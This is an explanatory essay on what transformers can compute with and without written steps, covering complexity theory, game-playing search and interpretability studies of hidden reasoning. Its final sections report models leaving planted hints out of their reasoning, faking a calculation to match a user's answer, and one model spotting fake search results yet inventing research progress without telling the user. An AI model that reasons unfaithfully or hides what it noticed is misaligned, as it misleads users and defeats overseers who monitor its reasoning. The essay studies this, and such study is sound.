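Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes if at least a set number of them are yes. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the depth stays the same as the input gets longer, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of 1,000 bits, a TC0 circuit might have a billion gates (1,000 cubed) but a depth of only ten.

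A transformer with a fixed number of layers can provably solve only problems in TC0 if it has to answer at once. Each layer does the arithmetic for every position at the same time, and a circuit with a fixed number of levels of gates can reproduce that arithmetic. If a layer takes 20 levels, a 100-layer model takes 2,000, whether it reads a thousand tokens or a million. A longer input therefore lets the model do more operations in parallel but doesn't let it do more steps in sequence.

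TC0 circuits can still do many tasks, such as adding a long column of numbers, multiplying two long numbers or sorting a list. Tasks that are probably beyond them include solving systems of linear equations, some kinds of planning, and working out whether a network contains a route from one point to another.

This conclusion is only probable because part of the argument rests on a conjecture. A single pass provably stays within TC0, but nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Nearly all specialists believe it is smaller, but if they are wrong, a single pass might do far more than it seems able to.

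The proof also assumes that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, about 10 bits for a text of 1,000 tokens and 20 bits for a million. This is a mild assumption, since real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. Earlier proofs that a transformer can compute anything needed infinitely precise numbers, each of which could store unlimited information. More importantly, the theorem covers only exact answers on inputs of every length. It does not rule out a model that solves every small case or gets most of the large ones right.

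Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that this weakness comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers fast to train, and that any equally parallel design should have a similar limit. Loops and continuous thoughts avoid the limit by making some of the computation sequential again.

### What written steps add

The theorem no longer applies once a model can read its own output. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P when their chain of thought can grow as a fixed power of the input's length.

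In the proof, the model imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical picture of a computer. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. At each step, the rules use the current symbol and the machine's internal state to decide what to write, which state to enter and whether to move left or right. The transformer writes one token for each step. To produce the next token, it adds up all the moves so far to find where the head is. It then uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at that place, and applies the rule. The tokens together record everything the machine has done, so the model never needs to hold the whole tape in one vector.

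How much a model gains from writing out steps depends on how many it can write. The 2023 paper left open whether a very short chain, growing only logarithmically with input length, might add a little power. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) reports that such a chain does not take a model outside TC0.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | If *n* is 1,000 | What the model can solve |
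|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log *n* | About 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to *n* | About 1,000 | Also any task of reading the input once while tracking one of a fixed set of states |
| In proportion to *n*² | About 1 million | Also whether a route joins two points in a network |
| Any fixed power of *n* | No single figure | Exactly the problems in P |

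A short chain of tokens adds so little because it has a limited number of possible contents. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of two symbols can form 1,024 chains, and a wide enough circuit can check all of them at once to find the one the model would have written. A larger vocabulary allows more chains, but their number is still a fixed power of the input's length. A short chain of large vectors has far too many possible contents to check this way, so for short chains the small capacity of a token does restrict reasoning.

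These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training would find them. The proofs also use a slightly idealized transformer, in which attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses a different method to reach a similar result, that a transformer can imitate a circuit by writing about one token for each gate. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0. The practical objection to long chains is the amount of computation they require. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a quadratic chain takes on the order of a million forward passes, and a cubic one takes a billion.

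### Sixty-four links in six rounds

Suppose a network has 1,000 points, each with three one-way links to others, and the task is to find out whether a route leads from point S to point T. The shortest route has 64 links.

The obvious method is to start at S, mark every point one link away, then every point one link from those, and so on. This reaches T after 64 rounds and takes at most 3,000 lookups, because it follows each link at most once.

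A different method reaches T in 6 rounds. It starts with a table of every pair of points joined by a direct link. The first round checks, for every pair, whether the first point links to some third point that links to the second. The table then covers all routes of up to 2 links. Repeating the check on each new table extends this to 4 links, then 8, 16, 32 and 64. But each round checks a million pairs against 1,000 possible midpoints, so the six rounds take 6 billion checks, 2 million times as much work as the obvious method.

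Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper turns the doubling method into a looped transformer. The transformer has 17 layers to set up the table, 2 layers that repeat, and 1 layer to read off the answer. One of the repeated layers records, for each pair of points and each midpoint, whether both halves of the route exist. The other records whether any midpoint worked. A distance of 64 takes six loops through the repeated layers, for a total of 30 layers. The transformer does this work on blank tokens added to the input, one for every combination of two endpoints and a midpoint.

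By the paper's calculation, an ordinary 32-layer model could in principle handle any network of up to 128 points, and an 80-layer model could handle up to 2.1 billion, which the paper describes as practically unlimited. That is true only of depth, because the construction also needs about 2 million blank tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion. A machine that "saw" the connection in a large network in a few rounds would therefore have to be impossibly wide.

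Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether trained models follow the theory, using a task that needs no blank tokens. The model reads a series of rearrangements of five objects and must report the arrangement after each one. They trained ordinary transformers of different sizes on 100 million series and measured how long a series each could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy. According to the line they fitted to the best runs, 12 layers are enough for about 55 rearrangements and 24 layers for about 310. Making the model wider hardly helped, as doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about 7 rearrangements. By a similar fit, a six-layer model would need vectors of several hundred trillion numbers to match the 24-layer one.

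Doubling works for both tasks because a machine can summarize later steps before it finishes the earlier ones. It can work out which points lie 32 links beyond X without knowing whether S leads to X, and it can combine the fortieth and forty-first rearrangements without knowing the arrangement they start from.

Many problems do not seem to allow this. If every rule in a logic puzzle has the form "if A, then B", checking whether a conclusion follows is the same as finding a route through a network, and doubling works. If the rules can have two conditions, as in "if A and B, then C", the problem becomes one of the hardest in P, because a stretch of the argument can depend on facts established anywhere else. If a widely held conjecture is true, no machine of reasonable width can solve all such puzzles in a number of rounds that grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of their size. According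 to the paper, evaluating an arbitrary circuit and solving linear equations are also among the hardest problems in P. A more powerful machine might get through the rounds faster, and reasoning in vectors might let it do more in each round, but it would still need a long series of them.

### Many places in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer reasoning in continuous thoughts can solve the same route-finding problem. It can do so in as many vector steps as there are links in the longest of the shortest routes between pairs of points in the network.

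Each vector in the construction represents every point reached so far. For example, in a network of four points, A leads to B and C, and B leads to D. Each point has its own direction, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The model starts with A's vector. After one step, its thought is the vector (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0), an equal mixture of A, B and C. After two steps, it is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which also includes D.

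At each step, the first layer labels each link with its start and end points. The second layer compares the current vector with the start of every link and adds the endpoints of the links that match. A filter then removes faint traces of other points and gives the remaining points equal strength. At the end, the model compares its vector with two candidate destinations, only one of which is reachable, and picks the one with the greater overlap.

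This is the obvious method from the 1,000-point example, so the route of 64 links would take 64 vector steps. It takes less work than written steps because one vector can represent all the branches at once, whereas a token can represent only one. A written chain could also reach the end in 64 tokens, but only if it took the right link each time. Otherwise it would have to go back and try other branches. For a transformer of fixed depth, the best known written method takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of points. But Zhu and colleagues list whether a faster written method exists as an open problem, so the advantage of vectors has not yet been proved.

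The construction also needs very wide vectors. It gives every token a direction at right angles to all the others and keeps three copies of that space, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require more than 300,000 numbers per vector. The paper suggests that a trained model could pack the directions more tightly by letting them overlap slightly.

The vector in this result holds a set of points, which is simpler than the many lines of thought people often say it holds. Suppose a model has to represent two possibilities, that *x* is 1 and *y* is 2, or that *x* is 3 and *y* is 4. If it adds the vectors for these four facts, the sum is the same as for *x* = 1 with *y* = 4 and *x* = 3 with *y* = 2. To keep the possibilities separate, it needs a different direction for each combination, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Adding vectors works well for places on a map, but it is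 much less clear that it would work for half-finished proofs.

Small trained models do learn something like the construction. On puzzles that took three or four links, a two-layer model with continuous thoughts was almost always right. With written steps, the same model got about 75 percent right and a 12-layer model got 83 percent, where guessing would give 50. Zhu and colleagues found that the vectors overlapped most with points that the search could have reached by then, even though the model was trained on only one correct route per puzzle. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains this for a simplified two-layer model. The model's preference for any one matching link stays limited during training, so it keeps several branches open.

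The written model in this comparison had a disadvantage largely unrelated to its use of words. It learned to write only the correct route, so it had to guess the right branch at the first step, before searching. A model that writes out its search should do better, and later experiments support this.

### Parallel work and random choices

Those experiments come from *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Xu and Sato treat a reasoning problem as a diagram of small calculations, with arrows from each calculation to those that use its result. For example, adding 64 numbers in pairs takes 32 additions, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the diagram contains 63 additions but is only 6 levels deep.

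A chain of thought handles the diagram one calculation at a time, so the number of tokens it needs grows with the number of calculations, here 63. A looped transformer or a chain of continuous thoughts can do a whole level at once, so it needs only as many rounds as there are levels, here 6. The model must be large enough to hold all the results of a level together, and the proof allows a different, larger model for each problem size. If another standard conjecture about circuits is true, reasoning in vectors has an advantage whenever both kinds of model are limited to a small number of steps (some fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length).

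Xu and Sato taught the model that writes out its reasoning to follow an explicit step-by-step method. On networks of 32 points, it got 88 percent of connections right with 32 written steps and 100 percent with 64. A looped model got 99 percent right with 6 loops, about a tenth as many rounds as the 64 written steps. Each loop takes more arithmetic than writing a token because it recomputes every position. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take a similar time on modern chips, which are good at parallel arithmetic and slow at fetching stored results.

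They also prove a result in favor of written reasoning. Some problems ask how many solutions exist, and counting them exactly may take too long. For example, 50 on-off switches have about 10^15 settings, too many to check one at a time. But a program can try 10,000 settings at random. If 3,000 meet the condition, the true share is about 30 percent, with a typical error of half a percentage point. For some of these problems, more refined versions of the method give reliable estimates even when solutions are rare.

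A model that writes out its chain of thought can use a method that relies on chance, because the program picks each token partly at random and the model can then read what was picked. A looped model makes no random choices until it produces a token of its answer, so it would need a method that works without chance. Xu and Sato assume that no such method is fast enough for some counting problems, and conclude that written reasoning can do something on these problems that reasoning in vectors cannot. When they trained models to produce valid colorings of a network at random, the model that reasoned in writing covered the possibilities fairly evenly, while the looped one repeatedly produced a small group of them.

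This advantage is less certain than the other one. Many complexity theorists expect that deterministic methods can replace random choices in any efficient algorithm, and if they are right, the assumption behind the proof is false. The benefit also comes from randomness rather than from words. An engineer could include random numbers in a looped model's input, and the model could then run the same kind of experiment in its hidden states.

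### Turning search into intuition

Game programs provide the clearest measurements of intuition against step-by-step search, because researchers can switch off the search and let the network play alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues did this with DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75 percent of games. By the usual formula, the 2,130-point gap would give the network alone about one win in 200,000 games against the full program.

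The network still played impressively on its own, rated only 89 points below an earlier AlphaGo program that used search and had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. The network chose each move in a single pass over the board and its recent history, without exploring possible continuations.

It had acquired this ability from search. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these to explore possible continuations. At every branch, it favors moves with a high average estimate so far, with a bonus for moves that it has rarely tried and to which the network gives a high probability. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network once and uses the new estimate to update the averages of the moves that led there. After 1,600 such trials, it plays one of the moves it has explored most.

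Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B 30 percent, but the search finds a strong reply to A and uses 1,200 of its 1,600 trials on B. Training then moves the network's probability for B, before any search, toward 75 percent. It also moves the network's estimate of the winner toward the game's actual result. The next search starts from a network that already favors B, so it can use its trials on the moves that follow. DeepMind (2017) described the program as its own teacher. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, it beat its strongest predecessor by 89 games to 11.

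Some knowledge was hard to acquire in this way. A "ladder" is a sequence of forced moves that can run across the board, and its outcome may depend on a single stone at the far end. Human beginners learn to read ladders early by following them one move at a time. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, which Silver and colleagues found surprising. A possible explanation is that each move in a ladder depends on the one before, so a glance at the overall pattern gives little help.

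In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a transformer to reproduce the results of search directly. They took 10 million chess games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. These estimates gave them 15 billion training examples and would have taken a single processor about 24 years to compute. They trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates, and had it play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

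In fast games on Lichess, the chess model reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Hardly any of the positions beyond the opening were in its training data, so it could not have memorized the answers. Against other programs its rating was 2,299, while Stockfish was rated 2,713 when given the same thinking time it had used to label the training examples. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the model's lower rating against programs. People resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

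They also ran a tournament that included two other chess programs, each with and without search. The table shows these results next to those for AlphaGo Zero. Ratings for Go and chess are on separate scales. For AlphaZero and Leela, the figure without search is the higher of the ratings from two ways of using the network alone.

| Program | Without search | With search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
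| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |
| The 270-million-parameter transformer and its teacher, Stockfish | 2,299 | 2,711 | 412 |

Search helped in every case, but better networks can narrow the gap. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, presents a network that Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge is stronger than theirs at a similar size and needs less computation. Without looking ahead, this network recognized a "fortress", a position where the weaker side can hold out forever. Search programs often misjudge fortresses because no finite sequence of moves shows that an attack will never succeed. The network also found a famous long king march from one of Nigel Short's games. These are selected examples, but they show that a quick evaluation can capture some plans that would take many moves to spell out.

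### Where the transfer stops

The chess transformer sometimes failed to finish games it was winning easily. Its training data gave every forced win the same score of 100 percent, so it could not distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. It also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it might begin one winning plan, switch to another, and end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the transformer's top five moves all looked almost certain to win, so the rating of 2,895 includes a little help from search.

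Adding layers without adding parameters made little difference in the team's tests. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 percent of chess puzzles. Larger networks played better, but the tournament rating rose by 234 points when the size went from 9 million to 136 million parameters and by only 40 when it then doubled. The team says it is unclear whether further growth would close the gap with the chess engine Stockfish.

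Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. A fixed-depth transformer therefore cannot play perfectly on boards of every size, even if it writes a chain of thought whose length is polynomial in the size of the board. This limit does not depend on any unproven conjecture. Ordinary chess is played only on a board of 64 squares, so the theorem does not determine how well a network could play it.

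Training a network on the results of search works when new cases resemble old ones. The program does an enormous amount of step-by-step work in advance, and the network learns which features of a position go with which results. Chess masters seem to do something similar when they recognize familiar groups of pieces. This training helps less when a small change reverses the answer, as a single stone can in a Go ladder.

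Some problems appear to have no patterns to learn. In 1996, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed a puzzle that involves squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large number, the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can skip almost all of the work, but for anyone else, the only known way to get the result of a million squarings is to do them one after another. Extra processors hardly help, and there is no reason to think that studying a billion solved examples would either.

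Intuition and search are also more useful together than either is alone. A Go board has 361 points, so there are almost 130,000 possibilities for the first two moves alone, too many for 1,600 trials to cover. AlphaGo Zero's search could look far ahead because the network had already ruled out most moves. Each improvement in the network made further search more useful. After 40 days of training the network on the results of search, adding search still raised the program's rating by more than 2,000 points.

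## What language models work out without writing it down

A language model's written reasoning might be its thinking, or only a partial record of work done mostly in its hidden states. Researchers have investigated this by tracing what happens inside a single forward pass, and by checking whether a model's written reasoning mentions things they found had changed its answer. Which description is right seems to depend largely on whether the model could have reached its conclusion without writing.

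### Inside a single pass

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answered particular prompts. They trained a second network to imitate the model's layers using components called features, many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or numbers that end in 6. For each prompt, they then mapped which features strengthened or weakened which others.

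The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used Texas as a middle step, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The map also showed a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly relied on simple association.

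To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other used only the last digits and looked up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and the model had presumably learned to describe it from textbooks, separately from learning to add.

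The model wrote the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. If the model had written out the carrying first, later passes would have had those digits as input, and the explanation could have been part of the calculation.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also traces an imitation of the model, so they confirmed steps such as the one about Texas by changing the original model.

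### Silent steps that have names

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for unspoken concepts like Texas in later Anthropic models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from the fact that a small change to a hidden state spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the model's final hidden states, at the same position and at later ones. For each layer *ℓ*, they averaged these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts:

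*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*), for *t′* ≥ *t*

Here *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the hidden state at layer *ℓ* and position *t*. The result is a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix. Combining it with the step that turns final hidden states into token scores gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at layer *ℓ*. On average over all sorts of text, pushing a hidden state in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to write "spider" now or later. Researchers can use this tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, to list the words whose directions best match any hidden state.

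The "J-space" is the set of states formed by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. The lens finds meaningful content from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the output, where the directions begin to show only the next word.

In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced only the hidden state's "spider" component with an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that each depended on an unstated intermediate fact, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to fit the replacement in 70 percent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent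 for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8" by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the middle fact took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answers. The order of steps was also visible when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything. The lens showed 21 at the top of the list first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 near the end.

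Another experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the hidden state. The researchers built a vector for each unspoken fact without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the fact in different ways. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part was typically 10 to 15 percent of the vector, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28 percent. When they also held the J-space fixed, so that the swapped fact could not re-enter it in later layers, swapping the remainder changed the answer on 6 percent.

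Language models do a lot of unwritten computation that does not pass through the J-space. When the team gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model can also break lines at about the right width, which requires tracking how many characters it has written, without any number appearing in the J-space. If someone asks for the count, the number does appear there, and changing it changes the reply.

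Finally, the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write, and tested it on 14 tasks. The model remained almost as good at judging the sentiment of a text and answering multiple-choice questions. Under the heaviest suppression, its accuracy fell to almost zero on questions that required it to work out an intermediate fact without writing it down. Anthropic's summary overstates the damage when it says the model lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". The affected model did much better on grade-school math problems when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps held results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its J-space.

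### Whether silent thought is still verbal

A model's unwritten reasoning may therefore still depend on concepts that have words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can act only by producing tokens, so it is convenient for its layers to exchange results in a format close to its vocabulary. They predict that models that also generate images might develop a visual part of this format. If they are right, a model that stopped writing out its reasoning would not necessarily stop thinking in concepts that have words.

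However, the method is biased toward this conclusion, because the lens has one direction for each token and so everything it finds has a name. In tests, the unnamed rest of the hidden state had little effect of its own, which partly answers this objection, but those tests used facts that have one-word names, such as countries. In other, less successful tests, the team swapped the subject of a simple question, such as a country or a number, and the answer that fit the new subject ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials. Swapping number words worked poorly, and the researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way that the lens misses.

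A list of words also lacks the structure of a language. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the legs belong to the spider or that there are eight of them. The model may well keep track of such relations, but the lens can't show how. So the findings are evidence that the model has something like an inner vocabulary, but they leave open whether it has the inner grammar that Fodor argued for.

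The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which specialized brain systems broadcast information to all the others. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that language models reproduce the brain's version of this workspace, or that every plan a model makes must appear in the J-space, since a well-practiced behavior might bypass it. They take no position on whether a model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the scientists who developed the brain theory, respond in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They exchanged several rounds of questions with the Anthropic team while its report was still changing, which is useful scrutiny but not an independent replication.

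### Answers given at once

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has measured how well models solve math problems when they have to answer immediately. In December 2025, he reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the competition problems that would take a person 3.5 minutes. Across successive models, that time had doubled about every nine months. He got the human times by asking Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical entrant in a US high-school mathematics contest would need, and he notes that real human timings would be better. A model that recognizes the type of problem may also need only a few steps to solve one that takes a person several minutes.

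Chaining facts together is a cleaner test because the number of steps is known, but shortcuts are hard to rule out. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and then recall that year's host, but it could also answer "United States" because her name often appears near it. They removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. On the remaining questions, the best models combined facts they knew in about 80 percent of cases when the middle fact was a country, but in only about 5 percent when it was a year.

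*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts so that no existing text could contain the answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing, but could succeed when only one was invented. For example, a model that had learned which country an imaginary person lives in might be able to name that country's currency. Facts a model has seen many times in varied text seem easier for it to use without writing than facts it has only recently learned.

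In January 2026, Greenblatt published results for newer models on questions that require combining two or three facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). GPT-4 had got about 10 percent of the two-fact questions and 4 percent of the three-fact ones right. The table shows the percentages for two models from 2025 when they answered straight away and when they answered with a count from 1 to 300 added to the prompt.

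| Model | Two facts, at once | Two facts, after counting | Three facts, at once | Three facts, after counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

With four facts, every model did about as well as guessing. The newer models had clearly improved, but the longest chain any of them could handle was still far shorter than those they can handle in writing.

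### Thinking over dots

The numbers from 1 to 300 help even though they have nothing to do with Tesla. They are filler, tokens that contain no information about the problem. Each filler token gives the model another position at which to work on the question, so a hundred dots allow a hundred more calculations in parallel, but they don't add layers to the model.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) introduced the idea with small transformers trained from scratch. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero under a special rule for addition. With 12 items there are 220 groups of three, and a model can check them all at the same time. Models that produced a row of filler dots before answering did better than models that answered immediately, and their lead grew as the lists got longer. But they learned to use the dots only if their training also included examples with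 suitable written steps. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler, though the paper warned that this might change at larger scale.

This had changed by December 2025, when Greenblatt found that filler raised Opus 4.5's score on a set of fairly easy competition problems from 45 to 51 percent. Repeating the problem several times helped about as much. Apparently nobody had set out to train this ability.

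*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) shows what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do during the filler. On questions that combine several facts or small calculations, the separate facts appeared in early layers and their combination only in late ones. The researchers then replaced the vectors stored at the filler positions for one question with those from a second question. The model's answer switched to match the second question, so the filler positions were part of the calculation.

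The same study recovered the hidden intermediate values from the vectors alone, without knowing the right answers. With another language model interpreting the output, the method identified 82 to 94 percent of them correctly. The text itself contained only dots. But the tasks split neatly into parts, so a researcher would know roughly what an intermediate value should look like. The intermediate results of an open-ended plan would be harder to recognize.

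Filler also has limits that written steps don't. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A model can solve this by writing a running answer, with about one token per digit. The paper proves that if the model writes only dots, the number it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the string's length. The proof covers a simplified transformer in which each attention calculation reads from exactly one position. It doesn't apply directly to real models, which can average over many positions and so can, in principle, count the 1s. In an experiment, though, dots did not help a trained transformer handle longer strings.

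### What the written reasoning leaves out

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models mention using a planted hint. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switched to C, they took the hint to be the cause and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

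The researchers also trained a model by rewarding it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them almost every time, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

Lindsey and colleagues observed inside Claude 3.5 Haiku how a hint can produce misleading steps. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The model can't compute such a cosine itself, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives exactly 4. A map of the model's features showed that it had worked backward to 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the problem instead contained the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, the map showed that it calculated 0.8 from the question, and the written steps looked sound in both cases.

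A model can also notice something without writing it down. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.5 received invented search results claiming that the company had disbanded a research team. The model ignored them in its reply and described made-up research progress. While it was reading the results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently recognized a trick, but it did not tell the user.

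### Answers settled in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model settles on an answer before it writes any reasoning. They gave yes-or-no questions to five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. For each task, they averaged the hidden states at the last position before the reasoning began, over questions the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the same average for questions it answered "no". They used the resulting direction to predict the model's answers to new questions. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. The last column gives the chance that the method ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, where guessing would score 0.5.

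| Task | Correct with no written steps (%) | Correct with written steps (%) | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
| Judging sentences about sports | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

The prediction was nearly perfect on tasks where writing made no difference, and weakest on logical deduction, where writing helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models mostly worked out the logic problems while writing, but had usually settled on their other answers before they started. The smallest Gemma model was an exception. Writing didn't help it with the logic problems, yet its answers to them were hard to predict, probably because it was bad at them with or without writing.

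They also pushed the hidden states in the "yes" or "no" direction while the model wrote. This often changed the answer, and sometimes the written reasoning changed to support the new answer. After a push toward "yes" on a question about sports, one model wrote that the soccer player Lionel Messi is a basketball player and based its answer on that. In other cases it wrote true statements and then gave an answer that did not follow from them. But the researchers applied the push at every position, including the answer itself, so some of the effect may have come from changing the final word directly. When they tried the method on a model trained to reason at length, they could still predict some answers but could rarely change them.

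Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with such models in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They predicted whether a model would decide to call an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Changing the model's hidden states reversed between 7 and 79 percent of its decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning. A model can probably make a single choice like this without working through steps, so the result doesn't show that it reaches the conclusion of a long proof before writing the proof out.

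Being able to predict a model's answer is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model has already decided. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model writes one of the options, its hidden state contains information about the word it is about to write. A researcher may mistake this for the final answer. Even when the final answer can be read early, that does not show when the model committed to it. Similarly, a juror who leans toward "guilty" after the opening statements may be easy to predict but still open to persuasion.

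### When the model needs the text

Cox and colleagues tested whether models need their written reasoning by replacing the steps with "...". In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, the models changed at most 20 percent of their correct answers, so by this test they mostly did not need the steps. Cox and colleagues also replaced the steps with faulty ones that pointed to the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, where the models had hardly needed written steps, every model then changed more than half its answers. A model may therefore follow its written reasoning even when it doesn't need it.

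The planted hints in Anthropic's study were also easy to use without writing, since the model only had to copy a letter. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish this kind of chain of thought, which justifies an answer, from the kind that computes it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested the difference in 2025 with hints that revealed an answer only after a calculation. When the calculation was too hard for the models to do without writing, they almost always wrote it out, and a reader could see that they had used the hint.

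If a model can't solve a problem without writing, its text has to contain at least some of the intermediate results, though people may not be able to read them. The text doesn't have to explain why the model chose one approach over another, because a model can often make that choice in a single pass. A chain of thought can therefore record a calculation reliably but still be a poor guide to why the model did it.

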